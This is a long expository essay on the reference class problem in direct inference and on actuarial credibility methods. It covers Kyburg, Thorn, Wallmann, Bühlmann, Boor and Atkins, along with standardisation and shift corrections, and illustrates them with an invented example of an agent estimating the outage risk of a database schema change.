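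*A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg 2013, written in the early 1990s) uses covering intervals only when the original intervals conflict. When one interval lies inside another, the paper treats them as agreeing and keeps the narrower one. Under this version, the agent gets 1.2–3.1% and goes ahead, so two statements of what looks like the same rule lead to different actions.

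They also try to keep weak evidence from undermining strong evidence. In one example, a hungry agent has found soft, red berries on a rainy day. In past samples, 70–90% of red berries were good to eat, as were 30–50% of berries from rainy days, 70–75% of berries from the region and 35–45% of soft berries. Kyburg's earlier method gives a range that covers all four intervals, 30–90%. The modified method first sets aside any interval that contains a tighter one, which leaves 70–75% and 35–45%, and then covers those two to give 35–75%. They concede that the rate among berries with all four features could lie outside both ranges.

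Thorn wants a single figure instead of an interval. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rates in two competing classes. His method pairs each member of one class with each member of the other, and keeps only the pairs in which the event happens to both or to neither. The share of these pairs in which it happens to both is

*r*₁*r*₂ / [*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)].

The present case, paired with itself, belongs to this new class, which Thorn argues is more specific than either original class. Loui's program already used the same formula. Rates of 40% and 60% combine to 50%, and rates of 60% and 70% combine to 78%. The second result is higher than both of its rates because each class makes the event more likely than not.

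The formula performs badly on rare events. Suppose the agent had no record of schema changes on this customer's system and had to combine the 3% outage rate for schema changes with the 1.5% rate for the customer. The formula gives 0.05%, which is one-twentieth of the rate for the average change, even though both classes are riskier than average. This happens because the formula treats a rate of 50% as neutral, so it counts both 3% and 1.5% as strong evidence against an outage.

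Pollock's formula also uses the overall rate *u*:

*r*₁*r*₂(1 − *u*) / [*u*(1 − *r*₁ − *r*₂) + *r*₁*r*₂].

With *u* = 1%, the agent gets about 4.5%, which is higher than either rate alone. Thorn objects that Pollock takes *u* from the set of all objects, where almost any event is extremely rare, which gives peculiar results. For example, if *u* is 1%, two classes with rates of 50% combine to give 99%. An agent can avoid this by taking *u* from a sensible background population, such as all database changes. It would still assume that the two attributes affect the risk independently, which it can check only with data on the overlap. Kyburg once endorsed Loui's approach but later abandoned it because of counterexamples.

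### Estimating the narrow rate from the broad one

When the narrow class has some data but no precise rate, Thorn estimates that rate from the broad class. In one example, a company has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, and we know only that either 20% or 30% of the unit are NCOs. Thorn treats the unit as one of the many possible ten-person groups from the company. Among the groups that contain either two or three NCOs, 51.5% contain two and 48.5% contain three. The expected rate is therefore 0.515 × 20% + 0.485 × 30%, or 24.85%, and Thorn takes this as the probability that Bill is an NCO.

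Wallmann tests the method by raising the higher of the two possible rates, which lowers the estimated probability that Bill is an NCO. The estimate is 0.266 if the unit has either 20% or 40% NCOs, 0.246 if the higher possibility is 50%, and 0.216 if it is 60%.

This happens because arbitrary groups nearly always resemble the population they come from. A ten-person group with 70% NCOs is so unusual that, if the choice were between 20% and 70%, the method would give 20% about 156 times the weight. Larger groups vary even less. If the company had 1,000 soldiers and the unit 100, about 95% of the possible units would have between 17% and 33% NCOs. If we then knew that the actual unit had between 20% and 40%, the method would give 25.7%, and raising the upper limit to 100% wouldn't change the answer. So for large classes, the method ends up close to Kyburg and Teng's criterion of precision. Pollock's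 theory relies on the same fact about arbitrary subsets, which is why Wallmann rejects the theory.

People choose classes because they suspect a cause, and they are often right. For example, the 100 schema changes at peak hours led to 12 outages. Only about one in 100,000 of the possible groups of 100 schema changes contains that many. An engineer would hardly be surprised that busy databases fail more often, but someone who treated "peak hours" as an arbitrary group would have dismissed a 12% outage rate as practically impossible.

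Wallmann therefore replaces arbitrary subsets with the subclasses that people use for such inferences. The spread of rates across those subclasses serves as a prior, which gives the probability of each possible rate before one looks at the sample. One multiplies each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed sample if that rate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by these results. With little data on the narrow class, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. As data accumulate, the broad class loses its influence gradually, without the sudden jump in Kyburg and Teng's rules. Actuaries do much the same thing with a simple credibility formula.

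The method needs a prior, and Wallmann leaves open how to find it. The choice of prior can change what the agent does. Suppose that half of all customers have a 2% outage rate for schema changes and half have 4%, for an average of 3%. After 2 outages in 25 changes, the estimate for this customer is 3.4%, and the agent goes ahead. Suppose instead that 60% of customers have a rate of 1%, 30% have 4% and 10% have 12%. The average is still 3%, but the same 2 outages in 25 now give an estimate of 5.5%, and the agent calls the engineer. Both priors are invented, but an agent that knows only the broad rate of 3% can't tell which is closer to the truth.

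Wallmann mentions two ways to look for the prior. One is to collect many past inferences and see how far the rates in their subclasses differ from the broad rates. The other is to require the prior to have some reasonable property, such as an average equal to the broad rate. Both invented priors have that property, so it isn't enough. Collecting past inferences raises the original question again, because someone has to decide which ones are similar. The agent could use schema changes on other customers' systems, every way of dividing up database changes, or every subclass that anyone has used for anything. The collection may also be biased, since people notice and remember subclasses with striking rates. Other customers' records look like the most relevant source, but if the company has 25 customers, its 30 outages after schema changes average just over one per customer, so they provide little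 information about how much the customers' true rates differ.

### Gerrymandered classes

All of these rules can go wrong if someone chooses the members of a class by their outcomes. *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives an example in which 70% of dachshunds live to the age of twelve and Flint is a dachshund. The class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and it contains Flint. If there are 100 dachshunds, this class has at most 31 members, and only Flint could reach twelve. In the same way, the agent could put its present job in a class with the 970 schema changes that went well and report a risk of about 0.1% at most.

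Kyburg noticed the problem in 1961. He and Pollock later responded by allowing only "projectable" properties, roughly those that support generalisation, but they gave no test for identifying them. Thorn proposes one. When we apply a class's rate to a case, we assume that the event is as likely for that case as for a randomly chosen member. That assumption fails for Flint because we know that every other member dies young but don't know this about him. Thorn therefore rejects a statistic if we can calculate it only by separating the case, or a subclass that contains it, from members about which we know something different.

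The test also rules out less obvious cases. At least 90% of birds can fly. If birds outnumber sea tortoises ten to one, then at least 9 in 11 of the creatures that are either birds or sea tortoises can fly, but this is no reason to think that Herman the sea tortoise can. The agent could make the same mistake with its software. The class "schema changes on the old or the new version" includes the present job. Its outage rate is about 3%, but only because nearly all of those changes ran on the old version.

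Applied strictly, Thorn's test may exclude too much. Any class made up of past cases and the next case gets its rate entirely from the past cases, so the test would seem to block ordinary prediction too. To avoid that, the agent needs a reason to think that a new software version matters and a new day of the week doesn't. That reason has to come from knowledge of how databases work, as one would expect from Bolinger's account of relevant classes.

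### Does the narrowest-class rule contradict itself?

Williamson argues that Reichenbach's rule clashes with the standard Bayesian view, on which a person's belief given some evidence is a conditional probability fixed in advance by a single prior. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. The rule gives him a 17% chance of a cough if we know only his age, and 97% if we also know he has tuberculosis. If we know he doesn't have it, the rule still gives 17%, because 21-year-olds are still the narrowest class with a known rate. But the probability given only his age must be an average of the other two, weighted by the chance *s* that he has tuberculosis. This means that 0.17 = 0.97*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*), which is true only if *s* = 0. The rule's three answers are therefore consistent only if we are already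 certain that he doesn't have tuberculosis.

Williamson argues for keeping the 17% figure for people without tuberculosis, even though their rate must be lower. Otherwise, a mischief maker could undermine any estimate. He would only have to tell us, truthfully, that some features raise the risk of a cough and that Cheesewright doesn't have all of them. This is true of practically everyone, but by the same reasoning it would push the estimate below 17% by an unknown amount.

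The agent can reduce the difficulty by recording the size of each subgroup as well as its rate. Suppose it knew only that schema changes have a 3% rate overall and 12% at peak hours, and that a tenth of them happen at peak hours. It could solve 0.03 = 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9*x* to get the off-peak rate of 2%, instead of using the overall 3%. It could answer the mischief maker by pointing out that the job also lacks some features that would *lower* the risk. But Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine how far the two effects offset each other, so the agent would have to use judgment.

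Williamson's solution is to give up the fixed prior. Each time the evidence changes, a person sets their beliefs from scratch to match the narrowest class with an informative rate. If the evidence gives only a range, they make a cautious choice.

### Probabilities as predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which turns some features of a situation into a number. On this view, no event has a true probability that a method could get right or wrong. Methods are judged by whether they are calibrated on a set of events, which here means that their predictions add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so we can choose one we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem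 "is not actually a problem", which would make it unnecessary to search for a correct rule.

In the company's record, predicting a 1% chance of an outage for each of the 20,000 changes gives a total of 200 outages, which is the number that occurred. Predicting 3% for schema changes and about 0.9% for the rest also gives 200. But for schema changes alone, the flat 1% gives 10 outages, and 30 occurred. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on each set of events with the same stakes, the expected costs add up to the actual total cost. The flat 1% would therefore be fine for forecasting the company's total outage costs. It would be a poor guide to which changes need an engineer because it is the same for every change, and Höltgen accepts that good predictions must be informative as well as calibrated.

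This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that one of the agent's percentages must be the real one, and Hájek's view of conditional probability leads to a similar reply. The practical problem remains, because the agent still has to choose classes when it chooses the sets on which its estimates should be calibrated. If one of those sets is schema changes on this customer's system, it again has to rely on the record of 2 outages in 25 changes.

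Höltgen justifies trusting a method that was calibrated in the past by bounding how often samples mislead. If a method's average error over a whole population is 20 percentage points, at most about a tenth of samples of 200 would make the error look smaller than 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. The agent needs to detect smaller errors with less data. For samples of 25, the bound allows up to 97% to differ from the population by 5 points or more, so it offers almost no assurance. The argument also assumes that past and future cases come from the same population. Höltgen acknowledges that this is an inductive assumption, and the agent has a particular reason to doubt it because all 25 changes ran on the old software.

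## Combining a thin record with a larger one

An actuary would not feel obliged to choose between 8% and 3%. Insurers often have to set a price for a small employer or an unusual trade with very few claims, and for more than a century they have done it by averaging the group's own record with a larger one:

estimate = *Z* × (the group's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the complement)

Actuaries call the weight *Z*, which runs from 0 to 1, the credibility of the group's own record. They call the other estimate, which gets the remaining weight, the complement of credibility. In the invented database example, the group's own rate is the 8% outage rate for schema changes on this customer's system (2 outages in 25), and the natural complement is the 3% rate for all schema changes.

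Averaging helps because the two rates tend to be wrong for different reasons, the 8% because of luck and the 3% because it comes mostly from other customers. A weighted average can have a smaller typical error than either, and it avoids the sudden jumps of Kyburg and Teng's rules.

### Limited fluctuation credibility

The older method of setting *Z* starts with how much data a group needs before its own record can be used without a complement. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, traces the question to a 1914 paper by Albert Mowbray, who wanted to know how large an employer had to be for an insurer to rely on that employer's claims alone. In 1918 Whitney proposed a weighted average for smaller employers.

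The actuary chooses a tolerance *k* and a probability *p*, and requires the observed number of claims to fall within *k* of the expected number with probability *p*. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean. The requirement then becomes a minimum number of claims:

*n*₀ = (*y*/*k*)²

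Here a share *p* of a normal distribution lies within *y* standard deviations of its mean. For a 5% tolerance and a 90% probability, *y* is 1.645 and *n*₀ is 1,082 claims. A group with at least that many claims has full credibility, so *Z* = 1. A group with a smaller number of claims, *n*, gets *Z* = √(*n*/*n*₀).

Dean's chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains why the formula for *Z* has a square root. An average of *n* observations has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one observation, and multiplying the average by *Z* multiplies its variance by *Z*². If *Z*² is *n*/*n*₀, the weighted average has a variance of σ²/*n*₀ for any *n*. Luck in a small group's record therefore moves the estimate no more than it would for a group with *n*₀ observations, which is just enough for full credibility.

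Feldblum's *The Complement of Credibility* describes a traditional standard of 1,024 claims for car liability insurance. Under it, a group with 164 claims gets a weight of 40%. The agent's customer has only 2 outages, so under a standard of 1,082 outages the customer's record gets a weight of about 4%. The estimate is 3.2%, and the agent goes ahead. But the method leaves the tolerance to judgment. If the company widened it from 5% to 25%, the standard would fall to 43 outages, the weight would rise to 21% and the estimate to 4.1%, and the agent would call the engineer.

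Feldblum, following the actuary Gary Venter, argues that credibility weighting was designed for stability as well as accuracy. Suppose a regulator has no data on a new type of insurance and picks $670 at random as the expected cost per policy. After five years, a sparse record suggests $245, which is the best available estimate because the $670 was arbitrary. But customers are used to $670, so the insurer gives the new record only 40% credibility and moves to $500. An agent estimating the risk of an outage has no such reason to keep its estimate steady.

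The method also gives biased estimates if actuaries set *Z* from the number of claims they observed. In *Credibility*, Atkins imagines a group equally likely to have 20 or 30 claims. Even if the complement is exactly right, at 25, setting *Z* to √(claims/100) gives estimates that average 25.25, because bad years get more weight than good ones. In the agent's case, 25 schema changes without an outage would have given the customer's record no weight, so a record without outages, however long, could never bring the estimate below 3%.

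The method also ignores errors in the complement. Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, apply a tolerance to each part of the average. With a 5% tolerance and 90% probability, the weight *Z* on the customer's own rate can be at most 0.04, because it rests on 2 outages. The weight 1 − *Z* on the 3% rate, which rests on 30 outages, can be at most 0.17. The two weights must add up to 1, so no value of *Z* meets both limits. Baron and colleagues call this outcome "no credibility", since averaging two unreliable figures need not produce a reliable one.

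### Bühlmann's formula

The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann put credibility theory on a firmer mathematical basis. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann (1967) asked how an insurer could set rates without assuming that every risk in a class is alike. His approach combines an estimate from the risk's own record with one from the whole class, and gives more weight to the one likely to be closer to the truth.

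Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, gives a simple derivation. Suppose that each customer has its own true outage rate for schema changes, and that these rates vary around an average μ. Let *B* be the variance between customers' true rates. Let *W* be the variance within a customer, meaning how much the outcome of a single change varies around that customer's true rate, averaged over customers. If *n* now stands for the number of changes on one customer's system:

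- The customer's observed rate differs from its true rate because of luck, with a variance of *W*/*n*.
- The overall average μ differs from the customer's true rate because customers differ, with a variance of *B*.

When two errors are independent, weighting each estimate by 1 divided by its variance gives the smallest expected squared error. The customer's own rate therefore gets a weight proportional to *n*/*W*, and the overall average gets one proportional to 1/*B*. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives

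*Z* = (*n*/*W*) / (*n*/*W* + 1/*B*) = *n* / (*n* + *K*), where *K* = *W*/*B*.

*K* is the number of cases at which the customer's own record and the complement get equal weight. It is larger when single outcomes depend more on luck or when customers are more alike.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a customer with a true rate of *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) per change. The average of *p*² across customers is μ² + *B*, so *W* is μ(1 − μ) − *B*. To use the formula, the agent also needs *B*, which the totals in its table don't provide. Assume that customers' true outage rates for schema changes vary around 3% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then:

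| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between customers, *B* | 0.02² | 0.0004 |
| Average variance within customers, *W* | 0.03 × 0.97 − 0.0004 | 0.0287 |
| *K* | 0.0287 / 0.0004 | about 72 |
| *Z* | 25 / (25 + 72) | about 0.26 |
| Blended risk | 0.26 × 8% + 0.74 × 3% | about 4.3% |

The blended risk is slightly above the 4% threshold, so the agent calls the engineer. Blending improves accuracy modestly. Under these assumptions, the typical error across customers is 3.4 percentage points for a rate based on 25 changes, 2.0 points for the general 3% rate, and 1.7 points for the blend.

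The two methods can give very different weights to the same record. In an example from *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a small employer's dental costs average $593 over 30 observations, while the insurer's general rate is $700. Limited fluctuation credibility gives the employer's record a weight of 0.49, for a premium of $647. Bühlmann's formula gives it a weight of 0.92, for a premium of $602. The second weight is higher because average costs range from $400 to $800 across groups, which makes the general rate a poor predictor for any one group. Feldblum points out that under Bühlmann's approach a sparse record can get a high weight if nothing better is available, and a large one a low weight if the alternative is just as good.

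### The same answer from a beta prior

A Bayesian calculation gives the same 4.3%. The beta distribution is a common prior for an unknown rate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *x* events in *n* cases, the estimate becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), as if the forecaster had already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* cases.

A beta distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points has *a* = 2.15 and *b* = 69.60, which add up to 71.75, the value of *K* before rounding. With 2 outages in 25 changes, the estimate is (2.15 + 2)/(71.75 + 25), or 4.3%. The match is exact for every beta prior, as *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes.

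This is Wallmann's proposal in another form, with the spread of rates across customers as the prior. The actuaries add a shortcut, a formula that needs only the mean and variance of that spread. For the two invented priors used earlier to test Wallmann's method, the formula gives 3.4% and 5.5%, the same as the full calculation. But it can go wrong when the data are extreme. If half of all customers had a 2% rate and half had a 4% rate, 5 outages in 25 changes would produce an estimate of 4.3%, which is higher than any customer's true rate.

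### Where the between-group variance comes from

The decision depends on the assumed standard deviation of 2 points in customers' true rates. If it were 1 point, *Z* would be 0.08 and the blended risk 3.4%; if it were 3 points, *Z* would be 0.44 and the blended risk 5.2%. The agent should call the engineer if the standard deviation is more than about 1.7 points.

Dean lists three ways to set *K*. An actuary can choose it by judgment, pick the value that would have predicted best in the past, or estimate *W* and *B* from data. When an event either happens or doesn't, *W* follows from μ and *B*, so *B* is the hard part. It isn't simply the variance of the groups' observed rates, because luck would make those rates differ even if every group had the same true rate. The actuary has to subtract the part due to luck:

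*B* = (variance of the observed rates) − *W*/*n*

With many groups this works well, even if each group has little data. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* includes an exercise on 2,000 policyholders who made an average of 0.86 claims each over five years. If they all had the same true rate and claims followed a Poisson distribution, the variance would also be about 0.86. It is 1.14, which leaves 0.28 for real differences between policyholders. Each policyholder's own record then gets a weight of 0.24, so someone with 3 claims in the past five years can expect about 1.4 in the next five.

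With few groups, the subtraction gives unreliable estimates. In one of Dean's examples, one policyholder has 0, 3 and 0 claims in three years and another has 2, 1 and 2. Their averages differ by less than we would expect from luck alone, so the estimate of *B* is −1/3. A variance can't be negative, so Dean treats it as zero, which makes *Z* zero and gives both policyholders the same rate. In another example with two policyholders, but four years of data, *Z* is 0.71. The result also depends on the statistical method. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* has an example with three groups of four observations each, with group averages of 12, 13 and 8. The chapter uses maximum likelihood, which selects the variances that make the data most probable, and gets a weight of 0.74. Dean's method would give 0.83.

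Setting *B* to zero is a convenient convention, but failing to detect differences between two policyholders is little evidence that they are alike. Dean also warns that the formula is no longer optimal when *K* is estimated.

The agent's situation is closer to Dean's small examples than to the 2,000 policyholders. If the company has 25 customers with 40 schema changes each, luck adds about 0.0007 to the variance of their observed rates, while a true spread of 2 points adds 0.0004. An estimate of *B* from 25 customers has a standard error of at least 0.0003. Even if the true spread were 2 points, the estimated spread could easily be anywhere from zero to 3 points, and the blended risk anywhere from 3% to 5.2%.

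One way to get a firmer figure is to measure how much customers differ in their outage rates for all changes, where they average 8 outages each, and assume that their rates for schema changes differ in the same proportion. That assumption may be wrong, because a customer with huge tables could have trouble only with schema changes.

### Choosing the complement

Bühlmann's formula determines how much weight to give a complement, but someone still has to choose the complement, which brings back the reference class problem. If the agent kept *Z* at 0.26 but replaced the 3% with the 1.5% for all changes on this customer's system, the blended risk would fall from 4.3% to 3.2%. With the 1% for all changes, it would be 2.8%.

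Keeping *Z* fixed is a mistake, however, because a worse complement should get less weight. The 1% rate is 2 points below the average for schema changes, and customers' rates vary around that average by another 2 points, so the expected squared error of the 1% rate is 0.0008 instead of 0.0004. Using this figure for *B* raises *Z* to 0.41 and the blended risk to 3.9%. The correction makes up most of the difference, but not quite enough to change the decision back.

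Boor, in *The Complement of Credibility*, the paper that Feldblum was discussing, lists six qualities of a good complement:

- It predicts the group's future costs accurately.
- It is unbiased, so it isn't consistently too high or too low.
- Its errors are independent of the errors in the group's own record.
- The data are available.
- It is easy to compute.
- The actuary can explain how it relates to the group.

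Boor supports the statistical criteria with a formula for the expected squared error of the best blend. If τ₁² and τ₂² are the expected squared errors of the two estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the blend's is

τ₁²τ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂).

The accuracy of the complement, the estimate from the larger record, matters as much as the accuracy of the group's own record, because swapping the two estimates leaves the result unchanged. If the estimates are equally accurate, blending them halves the expected squared error when their errors are independent, but reduces it by only a quarter when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

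To show how to choose between a narrow and a broad complement, Boor uses an insurance class that cost $50 per unit of exposure last year. It belongs to a group of similar classes that averaged $55, and the average for all groups was $68. The overall average depends least on luck, but Boor thinks it is about $15 too high for this class, so he chooses the $55. He also rejects the class's own three-year average of $64 because it includes last year, so its errors are correlated with those of the $50 figure. By the same reasoning, the agent should prefer the 3% rate for schema changes to the 1% rate for all changes, which is more precise but seems to be 2 points too low.

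When no larger group fits, Boor suggests using the rate for a related one. An insurer that covers few picture-framing shops might start with its fire rate for art shops. Framing shops also contain wood and sawdust, so it might add 10% of the difference between the rates for lumberyards and art shops. The 10% is a judgment, but the reason for it is visible, so others can challenge it.

Another of his methods adjusts the small group's old rate by the recent percentage change in a large group's rate. In his example, the average cost for a group of classes has fallen from $782 to $750, so a class previously rated at $750 gets a complement of $719. The method could help with the new database software. Suppose the company has made enough changes of all kinds under the new version to see that the overall outage rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%. The agent could then raise the complement for schema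 changes from 3% to 4.5% without waiting for many schema changes to fail. It would be assuming that the new version raises both risks in the same proportion.

### Harwayne's method

Actuaries often have to choose between two reference classes, the same class of business in other places and other classes in the same place. Harwayne's method, which Boor describes, uses both by taking the class's rate from other states and adjusting it for how expensive each state is in general.

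In Boor's example, an actuary needs a complement for class 1 in state S and has data from states T and U:

| State | Class 1: exposure | Class 1: cost per unit | Class 2: exposure | Class 2: cost per unit | Overall cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 2.00 | 180 | 3.33 | 2.86 |
| T | 150 | 3.67 | 300 | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| U | 90 | 2.22 | 220 | 4.09 | 3.55 |

The calculation has three steps:

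1. Work out what each other state would cost if it had S's mix of classes. For T, this is (100 × 3.67 + 180 × 4.00)/280, or 3.88. For U, it is 3.42.
2. Divide S's overall cost of 2.86 by each of these figures. The resulting factors are 0.737 for T and 0.836 for U.
3. Multiply each state's class 1 cost by its factor, which gives 2.70 for T and 1.86 for U. Then average these, weighted by each state's class 1 exposure.

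The complement is 2.39. Without the adjustment, it would have been 3.13, because both other states are more expensive than S. Boor rates the method highly for accuracy and lack of bias, but it takes more work and is harder to explain.

The agent could treat its customer as state S and the types of change as classes. On other customers' systems, 2.9% of schema changes and 0.9% of other changes led to outages. At those rates, this customer's 25 schema changes and 375 other changes would have led to about 4.1 outages, but they led to 6. The factor is therefore about 1.48, which raises the complement for schema changes to 4.2%. Blending that with the customer's own rate of 8%, again with a weight of 0.26, gives 5.2%.

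But this counts the same bad luck twice, because 2 of the customer's 6 outages came from schema changes and raise both the customer's own rate and the complement. Excluding those, the customer had 4 outages, while the other customers' rates predict 3.3. That difference is too small to show that the customer's system is riskier in general. Harwayne's method is designed for whole states with many claims, and the agent does better here to keep the plain 3%.

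### The US professional standard

Actuaries in the United States who blend records follow *Credibility Procedures* (Actuarial Standards Board, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, 2013). In the standard, "subject experience" means the data under study, such as a group's own record, and "relevant experience" means other data that an actuary judges to be predictive. Relevant experience should resemble the subject experience in features such as demographics, coverage, and the frequency and severity of claims. If it doesn't and can't be adjusted to do so, the actuary should not use it.

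The company's other schema changes are the right kind of job, but they all ran on the old version of the software. If nobody knows how the new version affects the risk, nobody can adjust the 3% for it, and a strict reading of this rule would require the agent to discard that figure. But the customer's own 25 changes also ran on the old version, so it would make no sense to discard the 3% and rely on the 8%.

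If there is no relevant experience, the standard calls for the actuary to set the estimate by professional judgment, considering any subject experience available. An agent may lack the expertise for this judgment, in which case it could ask an engineer for the estimate.

Actuaries should also consider how far the relevant experience already includes the subject experience. The company's 1,000 schema changes include this customer's 25. Removing them leaves 28 outages in 975 changes, or 2.9%, and lowers the blended risk from 4.3% to 4.2%. The overlap matters little here, but it would matter more if one customer accounted for half of the record.

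The standard leaves much to actuaries' judgment. They may give a record full, partial or no credibility without a rigorous mathematical model, and they should disclose their method whenever they judge it appropriate.

### Why the usual weights may be too high

Atkins argues that actuaries often give their data too much credibility. A major reason is that the usual formulas treat observations as independent. Minnesota had at least 69,200 car crashes in every year he considers, enough for a year's data to get almost full credibility by any ordinary standard. If crashes were independent, chance would move the annual total by only about 0.4%, but the crash rate changed by more than 5% in four of ten years.

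Snow probably explains part of this. According to a line Atkins fitted to the data, 50 more inches of snow in a winter goes with about 5% more crashes per vehicle. A bad winter affects every driver in the state, so adding more drivers from the same winter doesn't average out its effect. Atkins suggests using more winters instead, for example by taking nine years of data for January to March and three years for the other months, and giving each winter month a third of the usual weight.

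Database outages can be linked in the same way. If engineers made several of the customer's 25 schema changes on the same night, one overloaded server could have caused both outages. Suppose such links make the 25 changes only as informative as 12 or 13 independent ones. *Z* then falls from 0.26 to 0.15 and the blended risk from 4.3% to 3.7%, so the agent goes ahead. The agent should check the dates and causes of the two outages before using the formula.

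Atkins also objects to the idea that enough data can justify full credibility. Limited fluctuation credibility and Bühlmann's formula both let *Z* reach or approach 1 as the record grows. But cars and workplaces change, so even someone who knew the past perfectly wouldn't know next year's rate. He suggests a formula in which *Z* levels off below 1. Dean calls it a major assumption that a group's true rate stays constant, and says the assumption is "easily violated in practice". The new database version may have changed the true rate, which is a reason to give less weight to all old records, including the one behind the complement.

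Adjusting old data introduces new errors. In an example with four years of costs that rise by about 0.1 a year, Atkins projects each year's cost forward to 2024 and averages the results. If he treats the trend as known, the standard error is 0.035. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend raises it to 0.087. The agent would understate its uncertainty in a similar way if it multiplied the old 3% by a guessed factor for the new software and trusted the result as much as the original.

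More elaborate statistical models still require judgment. A hierarchical Bayesian model could estimate rates for all customers at once and calculate the weights itself, but Atkins argues that someone still has to choose a distribution for the groups' true rates. He doubts anyone knows what distribution states as different as Wyoming and Rhode Island come from.

He also points out that a good complement is often hardest to find for the groups with the thinnest records. From 1995 to 1999, Montana's speed limit was whatever the police considered "reasonable and prudent", so car claims from other states were a doubtful guide to Montana's. For unusual types of business, he recommends looking outside the insurer's own data, for example at official injury rates. The agent's company could similarly ask the software's maker, or other companies already running the new version, how often their schema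 changes cause outages.

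## Correcting for a different mix of cases

A record from another company, or from the agent's own past, may contain the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. In the invented database example, 3% of schema changes led to outages, but only a tenth of them were made at peak hours. That 3% is too low for an agent that will make half of its schema changes at peak hours, even if no kind of change has become riskier.

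Direct standardisation corrects for this. Demographers use it to compare death rates in towns with different age structures. The analyst takes the rate for each kind of case from the old record and averages those rates in the new proportions. For the agent, that is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%.

In general, if *x* stands for a kind of case,

new rate = Σ P_new(*x*) × P(event | *x*),

where the sum runs over every kind of case. Harwayne's method includes the same step, and Waymo's benchmark uses it to match the districts where its cars drive.

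The 7% rate suits a policy that covers many changes. If the company has to choose one rule for the next 100 schema changes, letting the agent make them all would cause about 7 outages and cost 700 units, while handing them all to engineers would cost 400. But an agent that knows the hour of a change should use the rate for that hour. If it used 7% for an off-peak change, it would hand the change to an engineer even though the risk is only 2%. Using the hourly rates, it would make the 50 off-peak changes itself, at an average cost of 2 units each, and hand over the 50 peak-hour changes at 4 units each, for a total of 300.

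### Importance weighting

A real log might also record table size, customer and type of restructuring, so few old changes would match a future one in every respect. Importance weighting handles many features by giving each old record a weight,

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*),

which is the density of such cases among future jobs divided by their density in the record. (Density is the counterpart of a proportion for features that vary continuously, such as table size.) Off-peak changes get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and peak-hour changes get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 18 off-peak outages then count as 10 and the 12 peak-hour outages as 60. That makes 70 outages in 1,000 changes, or 7% again.

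The agent can estimate the ratio without working out either density. It pools the old records with a list of upcoming changes and trains a classifier to tell them apart. A case's weight is the classifier's odds that the case is new, multiplied by the number of old cases over the number of new ones. If 100 of 1,000 old changes and 100 of 200 upcoming ones fall at peak hours, the odds that a peak-hour change is new are 1, and its weight is 1 × 1,000/200 = 5.

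Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few records now supply much of the answer. A common measure of the loss, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced, is the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For the agent, this is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. Even that is too high here, because the formula uses only the weights, and the heavily weighted peak-hour changes also have the least predictable outcomes. The standard error of the 7% is about 1.6 percentage points, roughly what 240 ordinary records would give.

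Analysts sometimes cap large weights to reduce this problem. A cap of 3 would raise the agent's effective sample to about 540, making the estimate steadier. But it would also bias the estimate toward the old mix, lowering it to 5.75%, because the peak-hour changes would no longer get their full weight.

Standardisation and weighting both require that each kind of case keeps its old risk and that the record includes every kind of case the agent will meet. The new database software makes it hard to satisfy both conditions. If the agent treats the software version as a feature, the record contains no changes with the new version, and no weight can make up for that. If it leaves the version out, it can calculate the weights, but it then assumes that the version doesn't affect the risk.

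### Correcting for label shift

Label shift needs a different correction. Under label shift, the event becomes more or less common, but cases with and without it keep their typical features. This is most plausible when the event produces those features. For example, an outage may set off the same alerts however often outages happen.

Let π be the old overall rate of the event and π′ the new one. The correction multiplies the old odds for each kind of case by the same factor:

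new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

In the earlier example of label shift, the outage rate for schema changes doubles from 3% to 6%. The off-peak risk rises from 2% to 4.04%, just above the agent's threshold, and the peak-hour risk rises from 12% to 22%.

The agent can sometimes estimate π′ before it knows any new outcomes. It needs a warning sign that is more common in cases with the event. If the sign appeared in a share *t* of past cases with the event and a share *f* of those without it, and now appears in a share *q* of all cases, then

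π′ = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The formula requires *t* and *f* to differ, and it works poorly when they are close. "At peak hours" is a weak warning sign, because it applied to 40% of the outages and 9.1% of the successful changes. A one-percentage-point error in the new share of peak-hour changes would move the estimated outage rate by more than three percentage points.

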